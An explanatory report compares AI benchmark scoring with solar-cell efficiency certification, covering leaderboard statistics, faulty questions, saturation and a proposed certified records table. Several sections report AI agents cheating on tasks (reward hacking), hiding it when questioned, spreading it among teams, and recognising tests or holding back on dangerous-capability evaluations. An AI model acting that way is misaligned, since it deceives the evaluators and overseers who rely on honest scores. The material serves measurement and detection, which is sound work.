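The model in first place led by 2.61 standard errors. At a correlation of 0.56, that lead would remain significant with up to 17 hidden versions by the simplest calculation, but only 8 once Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in the other quantities they had to estimate. With 27 versions at the same correlation, their method rejected two of the three significant leads and could not be applied to the third, which passed the cruder test that makes no assumption about correlation. On a later edition of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after all the main corrections.

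The result depends heavily on a correlation that outsiders can't observe. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and tested them on 15,361 questions from two benchmarks. The versions' results on individual questions had a median correlation of 0.89. But the overall score gave both benchmarks equal weight, so most of its chance error came from the smaller one, where the versions agreed less. The correlation between overall scores was only 0.46, so chance could do much more to decide which version scored highest. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects instead of single questions as the random sample, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92.

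Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers to report how many candidates they tested and to provide a record showing that they fixed the list of candidates before seeing any scores. Another option is to choose the winner on one set of questions and publish its score on a different set. This is closer to what a solar test centre does when it remeasures a champion cell, and it doesn't require anyone to know k or ρ.

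### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model to suit the test, without using any of the test's questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of ordinary examples and data from the Arena. When they increased the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark designed to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.

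LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues note that the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%. The gain still might not carry over, because two tests can rank most models alike but give different results for a model trained specifically for one of them.

Private testing gives a developer more of this data. Singh's team received 5.9% of Arena's prompts when it entered one version and 19.4% when it entered three. Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models "to help them improve their models".

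If the Arena's visitors are typical customers, fitting a model to their preferences is a real improvement. The rating misleads when someone reads it as a measure of something else, such as how often a model is right about medicine. A developer that submits a version customised for the vote and sells a different one misleads even readers who interpret the rating correctly.

### Passing without doing the task

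An AI agent can sometimes pass a task without doing what the task was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. The grading program may still work exactly as written, in which case the score is an accurate count of passes but a poor measure of ability.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often this happens. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of 20 models on 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. These are some of the results:

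| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in the table mean little. Chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom, however. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios specifically to measure cheating, so a model that cheated in half of them might not cheat on half the tasks of an ordinary benchmark. The company pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

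The effect on a capability score can be large. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating:

honest pass rate = 41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%

The lower figure may understate what the models can do, since some of them might have solved the same tasks honestly. But the correction varied greatly between models. For some, the raw pass rate was as much as five times the honest one, so cheating can change how models rank as well as inflate their scores.

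Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. The strictest instructions that Kouremetis tried reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it.

How often a model cheats also depends on whether it has seen another agent's cheating accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with teams of agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A certifier therefore can't measure a model's rate of cheating once and subtract it from every score.

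### Why certifiers need the transcripts

Suppose two models each pass 60% of a benchmark's tasks, but one cheats in 5% of its passes and the other in 40%. Their honest pass rates are 57% and 36%. A certifier who sees only the scores would rank them equally. The difference shows up only in the transcripts, the complete records of what each model wrote and did.

A tester can block known shortcuts in a benchmark, just as a mask keeps stray light off a solar cell. But an agent can search for others that nobody thought of, so someone has to check afterwards how it passed.

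Asking a model whether it cheated is not enough to find out. Britain's AI Security Institute counted any attempt to go beyond the task's scope or break an explicit rule as cheating. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of the institute's cybersecurity test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often did not admit it when questioned, and CyberScoop quotes the institute's finding that they also often did not reason about cheating in their written chain of thought.

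Some agents are more open about cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a researcher who found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. A reviewer who searched only the written reasoning for such admissions would have missed the other 28%, so reviewers also have to check the agent's actions.

There are far too many transcripts for people to read. A benchmark of 500 tasks with five runs each produces 2,500, some of which cover an hour of work. The British institute, UK AISI, uses another AI model to read them, and warns that its rates are lower bounds because the model can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every case of successful cheating that it reported, but this only removes false alarms, because the reviewers never saw the cases that the software missed.

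A certifier could also have people read a random sample of the passes. If they read 100 and found no cheating, the true share of passes that involved cheating could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 would lower that limit to 1%. Reviewers also need clear rules, because even careful people disagree. In the leaderboard audit by Yang and colleagues, two people independently judged 117 points and agreed on 90.

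Developers sometimes withhold transcripts, for example to keep competitors from seeing a model's reasoning. A certifier who cannot see the transcripts should report the cheating rate as unknown. Treating missing transcripts as evidence of no cheating would give developers a reason to withhold more of them.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may notice that it is taking a test, perhaps because the task is unusually tidy or resembles a benchmark described in its training data. Anthropic warns that a model may then behave differently, and it found signs of this recognition in some of its own audit runs. For its main examples, the company chose transcripts in which the model did not mention a test. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, however, and the company doesn't regard this selection as enough to settle the question.

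Concern about models recognising tests is mostly about safety tests, where a model might behave well only because it detects signs that it is being watched. But it also happens on capability benchmarks. MIRI cites an Anthropic article from March 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6 recognising a test while working on BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark.

A model that recognizes it is being tested could get a capability score that is too high or too low. It might work harder than it would on an ordinary request, guess what the grader wants, or look for the published answers, any of which would raise its score. It might also hold back on purpose to avoid the consequences of a high score, such as tighter restrictions or further training. Holding back matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a score that is too low could lead a developer to release a model without adequate safeguards.

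If a model recognises a share r of the tasks as a test, and its success rate on those differs by d from what it would be if it did not recognise them, then

bias = r × d

If r = 30% and d = 5 points, for example, the score would be 1.5 points too high. Neither number is well known for any leading model. Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a lower limit for r, and d could be positive for one benchmark and negative for another.

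Testers can't always work out what a model believed, even with the full record. During a test by the British institute, an agent took real actions on the internet, and the researchers said they were not yet sure to what extent it had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

A solar cell's output depends only on physical conditions, such as the light and the cell's temperature, voltage and history, and not on the purpose of the measurement. These conditions can be hard to control, as the slow-responding perovskite cell in Dunbar and colleagues' round robin showed, but a laboratory can record and reproduce them. The same conditions produce the same current in a test centre as on a roof.

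A tester could come closest to reproducing the conditions for a model by giving it the same tasks twice, once presented as a benchmark and once as ordinary work, and comparing the scores. A clear gap would show that presentation matters. If there were no gap, the tester couldn't tell whether presentation made no difference or the model might have recognised both versions as a test.

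## Are the benchmarks themselves sound?

A certificate confirms that a laboratory measured something correctly, which helps only if the quantity is well defined. If a benchmark's answer key contains mistakes, its score is not well defined, however carefully someone runs the test.

### What fixes the meaning of an efficiency

A solar cell's efficiency is the ratio of its electrical power output to the power of the light striking it, under a fixed spectrum. It is measured with instruments whose calibrations trace back to national or international standards. The definition doesn't depend on who makes or lists the cell.

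Physics also limits how efficient a solar cell can be. *Magic solar milestone reached* (2008), a press release from Martin Green's university, UNSW, puts the theoretical maximum for an ordinary silicon cell at 29%. If a company claimed 31% for such a cell, researchers would know, without examining the cell, that something was wrong.

Benchmark developers have to choose the questions, write the answers and decide which replies count as a match. The maximum score is supposed to be 100%, but if 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%.

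### When the reference sunlight changed

In April 2008, the International Electrotechnical Commission revised the reference spectrum because scientists had learned more about how the atmosphere filters sunlight. The new version had more energy at the blue and red ends and, as Green noted, relatively less in the green. It also covered a wider range of wavelengths at uniform intervals, according to IEC (2008).

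The best silicon cell at the time came from the University of New South Wales. Sandia, a US national laboratory, had measured it in March 1999. Under the new spectrum its efficiency rose from 24.7% to 25.0%, and nine years after the measurement the university announced the first silicon cell to reach 25%. The increase was smaller than the uncertainty in the cell's efficiency, which was ±0.5 percentage points.

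The compilers of the efficiency tables converted the older results in the next edition, Green, Emery and colleagues' *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 33)*. Such a conversion doesn't require the cell, only its external quantum efficiency (EQE) curve:

new current = measured current × (current predicted from EQE under the new spectrum ÷ current predicted under the old one)

A 1% change in current hardly affects the voltage or the fill factor, so the efficiency changes by almost the same proportion as the current, after allowing for any difference in the total power of the light. The efficiency of the New South Wales cell rose by about 1.2%.

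The size of the correction depends on which wavelengths a cell uses. UNSW said that its own technology had gained the most, but it can't have gained more than every rival, because NREL's rough correction for cadmium telluride was twice as large as the one for silicon.

Not every old entry could be converted. Green, Emery and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Solar cell efficiency tables (version 49)* that the results had been converted to the new spectrum "where this was possible". The tables didn't print EQE curves until Version 36, so for older cells the compilers presumably relied on whatever data the laboratories had kept.

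Version 49 marks the 1999 silicon cell as "Recalibrated from original measurement". Two older entries, an indium phosphide cell from 1990 and a gallium arsenide cell from 1995, instead have a footnote about curves printed in Version 45. This may be a misprint, since the two footnotes have adjacent letters, but readers can't be sure which spectrum the figures refer to. The ambiguity matters little because both entries have an uncertainty of around 3%, which is more than the new spectrum changed most efficiencies.

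### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

Epoch AI made a much larger correction to its FrontierMath benchmark. On 12 June 2026 it released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms the figure:

| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
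| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The corrected and removed problems total 147, or 42% of the 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical and reports that scores rose for all models, while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. At the time of an earlier analysis, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. That analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, also reported that models had solved 57% of the problems. Since only 58% of the original problems turned out to be free of errors, the models may have been much closer to the highest score they could get than they seemed. The two figures could be close by coincidence, because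 a model can sometimes solve a flawed problem, for example if the mistake doesn't affect the final answer.

A simple model shows why the rankings could survive so many errors. Suppose that a share f of the questions are faulty and every model loses the mark on them. A model that would answer a share p of sound questions correctly then gets

score = p × (1 − f)

With f = 42%, a model with a true accuracy of 87% scores about 50%, and one with 80% scores about 46%. The order is right, but both scores are far too low, and the gap has shrunk from 7 points to 4. The old version could therefore still be useful for ranking models, though not for measuring their accuracy.

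Old FrontierMath scores are harder to convert than old solar efficiencies because no single conversion factor applies. If Epoch changed only a problem's reference answer, it can regrade a model's saved reply. If it changed the problem's wording, it has to run the model again, which is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the model.

To its credit, Epoch found these errors itself and published the count. But FrontierMath had been in use for 19 months by then. Even now, outsiders can read only twelve of the problems, so few people could have noticed the mistakes sooner.

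### How to find a faulty question

Checking every question by hand is slow and expensive. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University used the results of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks to decide which questions experts should check first.

Their method starts from the usual practice of summarising a model's ability in one average score. If that is justified, they show, the results should follow a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model:

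chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Under this formula, a stronger model has a better chance than a weaker one of answering any question correctly. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to get the others right too. If strong models often fail a question that weak ones pass, its answer key may be wrong.

For each benchmark, the team calculated how closely the results on each question matched those on the other questions. Experts then inspected the 50 questions with the poorest match. The experts included two licensed medical professionals for the medical benchmarks and a native speaker for the Thai one.

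| Benchmark | Questions | Flawed among the 50 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 997 | 42 |
| MMLU, five subjects from chemistry to foreign policy | 565 | 31 |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 998 | 23 |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 5,693 | 9 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 261 | 6 |
| OpenbookQA (common sense) | 500 | 2 |
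| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 271 | 2 |

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports these counts as percentages of invalid questions, including 42% for GSM8K. But 42 is the number of flawed questions that experts found among the 50 most suspicious ones. That is 84% of the questions they checked and at least 4% of the benchmark, since they didn't check the rest. The match with FrontierMath's 42% is a coincidence.

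Some flaws are plain mistakes. One econometrics question asks what a parsimonious model is, and the answer key lists "Includes too many variables", the opposite of the right answer. Another refers to "question 21", which the AI model is not given. In ThaiExam, text-recognition software misread a scanned Thai seven as a three, which removed the correct option.

Other questions are sound, but the grading program rejects correct answers to them. One asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K and found about 30 invalid, more than 90% of them because of grading problems like this one.

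Grading errors can change the ranking because they don't affect all models equally. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. Wrong answers in the key probably wouldn't have caused such a jump alone, since most good models lose the same marks to them. But a model that habitually writes its answers in a form the grading program rejects can lose marks that other models don't.

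The method can't detect a faulty question that every model gets wrong, because strong and weak models then show no difference. It may also flag a good question that tests an unusual skill. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models and at least ten organisations, which a new or private benchmark rarely has.

Finding the faults doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix them. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, described the reaction to their work as "mixed" in Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025). Most people agreed that benchmarks should be more reliable but were often reluctant to commit to maintaining them.

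### What the last few points measure

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Faulty questions matter most at this stage because they account for a growing share of the remaining errors.

Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 200 questions are faulty and every model is marked wrong on them. One model also fails 6 of the sound questions and another fails only 2, so they score 92% and 94%. The faulty questions account for 10 of the second model's 12 lost marks. The second model makes a third as many real mistakes as the first, but its 2-point lead is only slightly larger than the standard error of its score, 1.7 points.

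*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) describes how a benchmark is typically used. The best models score below 50% when it is released and improve until they level off at around 90% to 95%. Developers then move on to a harder benchmark. People tend to blame the remaining errors on flaws in the questions.

To find out whether that was fair, the MIT team took samples from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They corrected or removed the faulty ones. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions or reference answers.

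The remaining errors were real mistakes by the models. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model got everything right, so developers had been retiring these tests before their models had mastered them.

A high score can also be a warning sign. Vendrow and colleagues found that on GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the share of bad questions exceeded the leading models' reported error rate, so the models must have given the expected answer to some bad questions. They may have guessed what the question's author meant, or memorised the answer key, as some models apparently did with flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

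### How soon benchmarks wear out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They compared the first and fifth models on each leaderboard:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (first score − fifth score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. The team counts 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. The share with a high index was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

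The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions. A test of 198 questions is therefore treated as having 14. If the top model scores 96% on that test and the fifth scores 93%, the index is 0.88, but with all 198 questions it would be 0.18. When the team used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

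The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so a benchmark on which five models are stuck at 30% would count as saturated. The team calls that case stagnation and acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate, but a benchmark can clearly lose much of its usefulness within two years.

Hiding the questions didn't seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, as expected from their smaller standard errors.

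Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months, and that leading models gained 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year. On FrontierMath, Epoch measured about 10% for o3 in April 2025 and, 14 months later, 87% for Claude Fable 5 on Tiers 1–3, though part of that increase came from corrections to the problems.

Some solar records last for decades. The indium phosphide cell from 1990 was still the best of its type in Version 49, 26 years later. The silicon record has risen slowly, from 25.0% for the 1999 cell to 28.1% in 2026.

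Silicon cells are approaching saturation too. The record is only 0.9 percentage points below the 29% limit, and recent improvements are smaller than the measurement uncertainty. But researchers know why progress is slowing, and the efficiency scale continues past 29%. Cells that stack several materials have a higher limit, and Green and colleagues listed one at 38.8% in unconcentrated sunlight in 2016. Readers can compare that efficiency directly with a silicon cell's.

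When a benchmark saturates, testers have to add a harder one, and a score of 50% means something different on each. Epoch AI began with MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, then added harder problems modelled on the AIME competition as models approached the top score, and later added FrontierMath.

Saturation can also be good news. If the questions are sound and cover the skill properly, models that score near 100% have learned the task. A benchmark that no longer ranks the best models can still show whether a cheaper model is good enough.

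### What is one point worth?

Under standard test conditions, each percentage point of efficiency adds 10 watts per square metre (1% of 1000 W/m²). A panel of 2 square metres therefore gains 20 watts whether its efficiency rises from 15% to 16% or from 27% to 28%.

One percentage point on GPQA Diamond equals about two questions, but no standard sets the value of a question. On FrontierMath, a typical problem would take a specialist several hours and the hardest would take days, but each counts as one mark. Replacing 20 easy problems with hard ones would lower every model's score without any model getting worse.

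A defender of benchmarks could reply that standard test conditions for solar cells are artificial too. A panel on a roof rarely gets 1000 W/m² of light while its cells stay at 25 °C, because strong sunlight heats them. If a silicon panel loses 0.3% of its rated power for each degree of warming, it produces 9% less at 55 °C than at 25 °C. The efficiency listed for a fresh perovskite cell may also decline with time.

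The field uses these conditions anyway because a shared standard lets a buyer compare two panels, or a researcher compare a cell from this year with one from 1999. By the same argument, a benchmark doesn't have to resemble real work. School mathematics problems could be a good way to rank models if the problems stayed the same and the models that solved more of them were also better at other things.

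This is a fair defence of artificial tests, but many benchmarks don't meet its conditions. A test that saturates within two years is not a very stable convention. Stanford HAI also notes that models with strong benchmark results are not always useful in practice.

The solar convention also lets engineers use a panel's laboratory efficiency to predict how much electricity it will produce on a roof. They know how a panel responds to heat and weaker light, and can use weather records to estimate how much of each to expect. Other things being equal, a 28% efficient panel will produce nearly 4% more electricity than a 27% efficient panel of the same size. To make a similar prediction from a benchmark score, someone would first have to measure how well the same models do a particular job, then repeat this for every other job of interest.

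## What would a certified table of AI records look like?

Nobody appears to have published a plan for certifying AI scores modeled on solar cell certification. Many plans exist for outside checks on AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals in the US alone. But people cite other precedents, such as car crash tests, financial audits and student exams. Wasi and colleagues point to ISO 27001, an information-security standard that helped companies comply with European privacy law.

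The table below is therefore a sketch, not anyone's existing plan. It follows the rules of the solar efficiency tables, except where an AI model differs from a solar cell.

### Who certifies, and what exactly

The table can adopt the most important solar rule unchanged, counting a result only if a recognised laboratory other than the developer measured it. The compilers would publish a list of certifiers and the kinds of test each can run, since a laboratory that runs multiple-choice tests well may be bad at testing agents.

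Deciding who goes on the list is harder. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter accreditation, asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators and keep them independent. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

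Whoever decides which laboratories qualify could borrow the round robin, with each candidate laboratory running the same open-weight model on the same tasks. Given how much repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified vary, five-run averages from two competent laboratories should usually agree to within 2 points. A laboratory whose hosting company cuts off long answers would probably differ from the others by more than that.

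The table should still show uncertified scores, but separately from certified ones. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, labels three kinds of score on its leaderboard: those the maintainers reproduced on private questions, those they could only recompute from the submitted transcripts, and those that were self-reported. Recomputing a score from transcripts catches arithmetic mistakes but not training on the public questions.

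Each entry would apply to one dated snapshot of a model. Current leaderboards are far less precise. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that only 61 of the 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had a single usable model tag. Some submitters wrote "claude-sonnet-4" and others "claude-4-sonnet" for the same model, and some gave a web address.

To hold a developer to its snapshot, the certifier would ask it to publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights, such as a hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how the developer could then prove to a customer that the committed model produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. Such proofs take a lot of computation for large models, so the table would have to rely on spot checks for now. The developer must also commit before it sees any questions, because otherwise it could train a version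 to pass them and commit to that one.

The name of the benchmark needs the same care, so the table would print a full description of what was tested. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a 99.4% score for GPT-5 "on MATH", which is the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced part of a 500-question selection.

### Harness, questions and cost

The table would have separate columns for scores from a standard harness and from the developer's own, much as the solar tables list whole cells and masked cells separately. The standard harness puts all models under the same conditions, while the developer's harness is closer to what its customers use. A record in one column would not imply a record in the other.

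*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a stricter exam, with sealed problems, entries frozen in advance and a single harness for everyone. A single harness is simpler, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes it. It can also handicap a particular model, as OpenCode did in Liu and Han's experiment. With two columns, readers would at least see that something was wrong.

Before the test, the developer would declare the effort setting and the number of attempts. The certifier would publish every result, so the developer couldn't have ten versions certified and show only the best.

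Solar records require a minimum area, and AI records would need a minimum number of questions. Two hundred fresh questions would be reasonable. At a score of 85%, the standard error would then be 2.5 percentage points, and the table would print the standard error beside each score. Running the test on the developer's servers exposes the questions, so certifiers could use them only once unless they can hide them. In August, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that tries to do this using cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

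The table also needs a column for cost per task, because a developer can often raise a model's score by paying for more computation. The compilers could keep a separate record for models that stay under, say, $10 per task.

The certifier would keep complete transcripts, check the passes for cheating, and publish the transcripts once the questions are retired. Stored transcripts also allow results to be recomputed, and AgentFairBench can do this for all its measures without running a model again.

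### When an entry lapses

A solar cell's certificate describes a device that its maker no longer alters. An AI entry would lapse and move to a list of historical results when the developer withdraws or alters the snapshot. Wohnig and colleagues mention a formula that gradually discounts old scores instead. Dating the original score seems better, because if a table shows 79% for a model that scored 85% two years ago, the 79% is not the result of any test.

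Compilers would also have to rescore entries when they find a mistake. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) documents four errors that changed the rankings on maintained public leaderboards. All four were in the software that ran the tests, so a review of the questions would have missed them. The paper proposes that maintainers publish a before-and-after table whenever they regrade, as the maintainers of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench did for its banking tasks.

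### An invented entry

Suppose a company releases a model called X and announces a score of 88%. A certifier then tests it on 200 fresh questions, and it gets 170 right. The current record is 84%. Everything in this entry is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | X, snapshot of 1 November 2026, commitment published before the test |
| Standard harness | 85% ± 2.5 (170 of 200 fresh questions, one attempt each) |
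| Developer's harness | Not submitted |
| Self-reported score | 88%, unranked |
| Cost per task | $6 |
| Cheating | None found in the 170 passes, so probably in less than 2% of them |
| Lapses | 1 November 2027, or when the developer changes or withdraws the snapshot |

The gap between 88% and 85% is not evidence that the company exaggerated. If the company also used 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points, which is larger than the gap. Leaked questions, a better harness or luck could each explain the gap.

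Under a "highest value" rule, model X sets a record, because 85 is more than 84. Under a rule that requires a significant difference, it doesn't. Suppose the old record holder got 168 of 200 on a different set of questions, for a standard error of 2.6 points. Then

lead in standard errors = (85 − 84) ÷ √(2.5² + 2.6²) ≈ 0.28

The usual 5% level requires 1.65. Model X would have needed 180 right answers, or 90%.

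If the old record holder's developer still offers the model, the certifier could make a fairer comparison by giving it the same 200 questions. Suppose it gets 168 right again, and only one of the two models is right on 20 of the questions. The standard error of the difference falls to √20 ÷ 200, or 2.2 points, so a 1-point lead is still far too small to be significant. The certifier would need about 2,700 shared questions to make it significant, or about 7,100 per model if the models answered different questions.

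The highest-value rule lets a model set a record by luck alone, especially when many models take the test, while the significance rule could leave a real improvement of a point or two unrecognised for years. The highest-value rule is less of a problem for the solar tables, because much of the uncertainty in a solar measurement comes from error shared by all cells measured at the same centre.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) groups models into tiers when a benchmark can't reliably distinguish them. Starting from the highest score, each model joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader. If it is, it starts a new tier. Because the leader owes its position partly to luck, an ordinary test would find too many differences, so the paper's method corrects for this. In simulations with ten equally good agents, the method wrongly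 split them 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for a more common correction.

The table could then list model X's 85% as the highest certified value and put both models in the top tier. The company could truthfully say that no certified score was higher, but not that its model had beaten the old record holder.

### How the existing proposals compare

Four kinds of proposal cover parts of this design:

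| Proposal | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors, modelled on crash tests and financial audits | Developers each using their own method | Leaked questions, and the choice of benchmarks |
| Proctored tests on secret questions (PeerBench) | Training on a long-public test | Leaks while a question is in use |
| Re-runs of a random 2% of submissions | Invented scores, if the penalty is heavy | Leaked or faulty questions |
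| Commit and reveal | Changing questions or marks afterwards | Whether they were any good to begin with |

Under the auditing proposal, a company would give an auditor access to a model at least a week before release and say which benchmarks it wants run. The auditor would run them with a standard setup, plus the company's own if asked, and publish the results on launch day. This comes closest to solar certification, but the auditor, not the company, should choose the benchmarks. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed how much the choice of benchmarks can exaggerate a model's ability even when every score is accurate.

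An auditor also has to trust that the company will release the same model it submitted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a kind of audit that could check this, because the auditors would have deep access to non-public information. But the paper is about safety and security claims, not benchmark records.

PeerBench, the system that Wohnig and colleagues designed, works more like an exam board. Contributors write secret tests, and at least three reviewers rate each one from −1 to 2. The average rating becomes the test's quality, and the test then counts towards a model's score with

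weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (contributor's reputation ÷ 100, at most 2)

or zero if the result is negative. A test rated 0 by its reviewers therefore still gets a weight of 0.6 if it comes from a contributor with a reputation of 200 or more. A newcomer's test with the best possible rating gets 1.4. The reviewers' own reputation depends on how well they agree with the consensus, so one who spots a mistake that the others missed loses by it. Wohnig and colleagues say that the formula is open to change, and both problems look fixable.

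The leaks are harder to fix. The design calls for a sealed environment, but in the prototype, contributors send their questions to servers that the developers control, so a developer could train its next model on them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a new model's first score may therefore be unreliable, and that the score becomes fair only after those questions are retired. Testing all models at the same time and then discarding the questions would be fairest, but the prototype scores each model on request because developers want quick results.

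Random re-runs are much cheaper than testing everything. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables of data, uses a thorough version: before an entry joins the main leaderboard, the maintainers review its code and reproduce a random sample of its results. Rerunning only 2% of submissions is a different matter, because a cheat would escape 98% of the time. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the condition under which cheating doesn't pay:

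loss if caught ÷ gain if not caught ≥ (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the chance of being caught. At 10% the loss has to be 9 times the gain, at 5% it has to be 19 times, and at 2% it has to be 49 times. Removal from a leaderboard is a much smaller loss than that. The rule would work better against a habitual cheat, who at 2% would have about an even chance of at least one re-run after 35 submissions.

A re-run also repeats any contamination in the original run. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators submit a contamination check for each benchmark, along with their settings, random seeds and uncertainty ranges. A contamination level of 0.40 or more would void the score. That limit looks lenient. If it refers to the share of leaked questions, a model with a true accuracy of 60% could have 39% of the questions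 in its training data, recall 80% of those answers and gain 12 points without having its score voided.

Commit-and-reveal schemes fix something in advance so that nobody can change it later. In the protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, called NoCherry, the owner of a private benchmark wants to show outsiders a sample of the questions without picking the good ones:

1. The owner computes a hash of each question, mixed with a secret random number so that nobody can guess the question from it.
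2. It signs the list of hashes and registers it with several independent servers.
3. A few seconds later, a public network emits a random value that nobody controls, and this value determines which questions the owner must reveal.
4. Anyone can check that the revealed questions match the registered hashes and are the ones that the value selected.

An owner who has to reveal 10% of 1,000 questions, chosen at random, will reveal at least one bad question 65% of the time if 10 are bad, and more than 99% of the time if 50 are. The errors in FrontierMath affected 42% of its problems, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly have included a flawed one. Reviewers would still have had to recognise the error, which isn't easy with research-level mathematics.

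The owner could try to cheat by registering the same questions several times and showing only the luckiest draw. Five hidden attempts raise the chance of concealing 10 bad questions from 35% to 88%. NoCherry allows only one registration per name to prevent this, but this works only if the owner can't easily get a new name. Each audit also uses up some of the secret questions. The team has tested the protocol only on its own local servers but plans to use it for a video benchmark.

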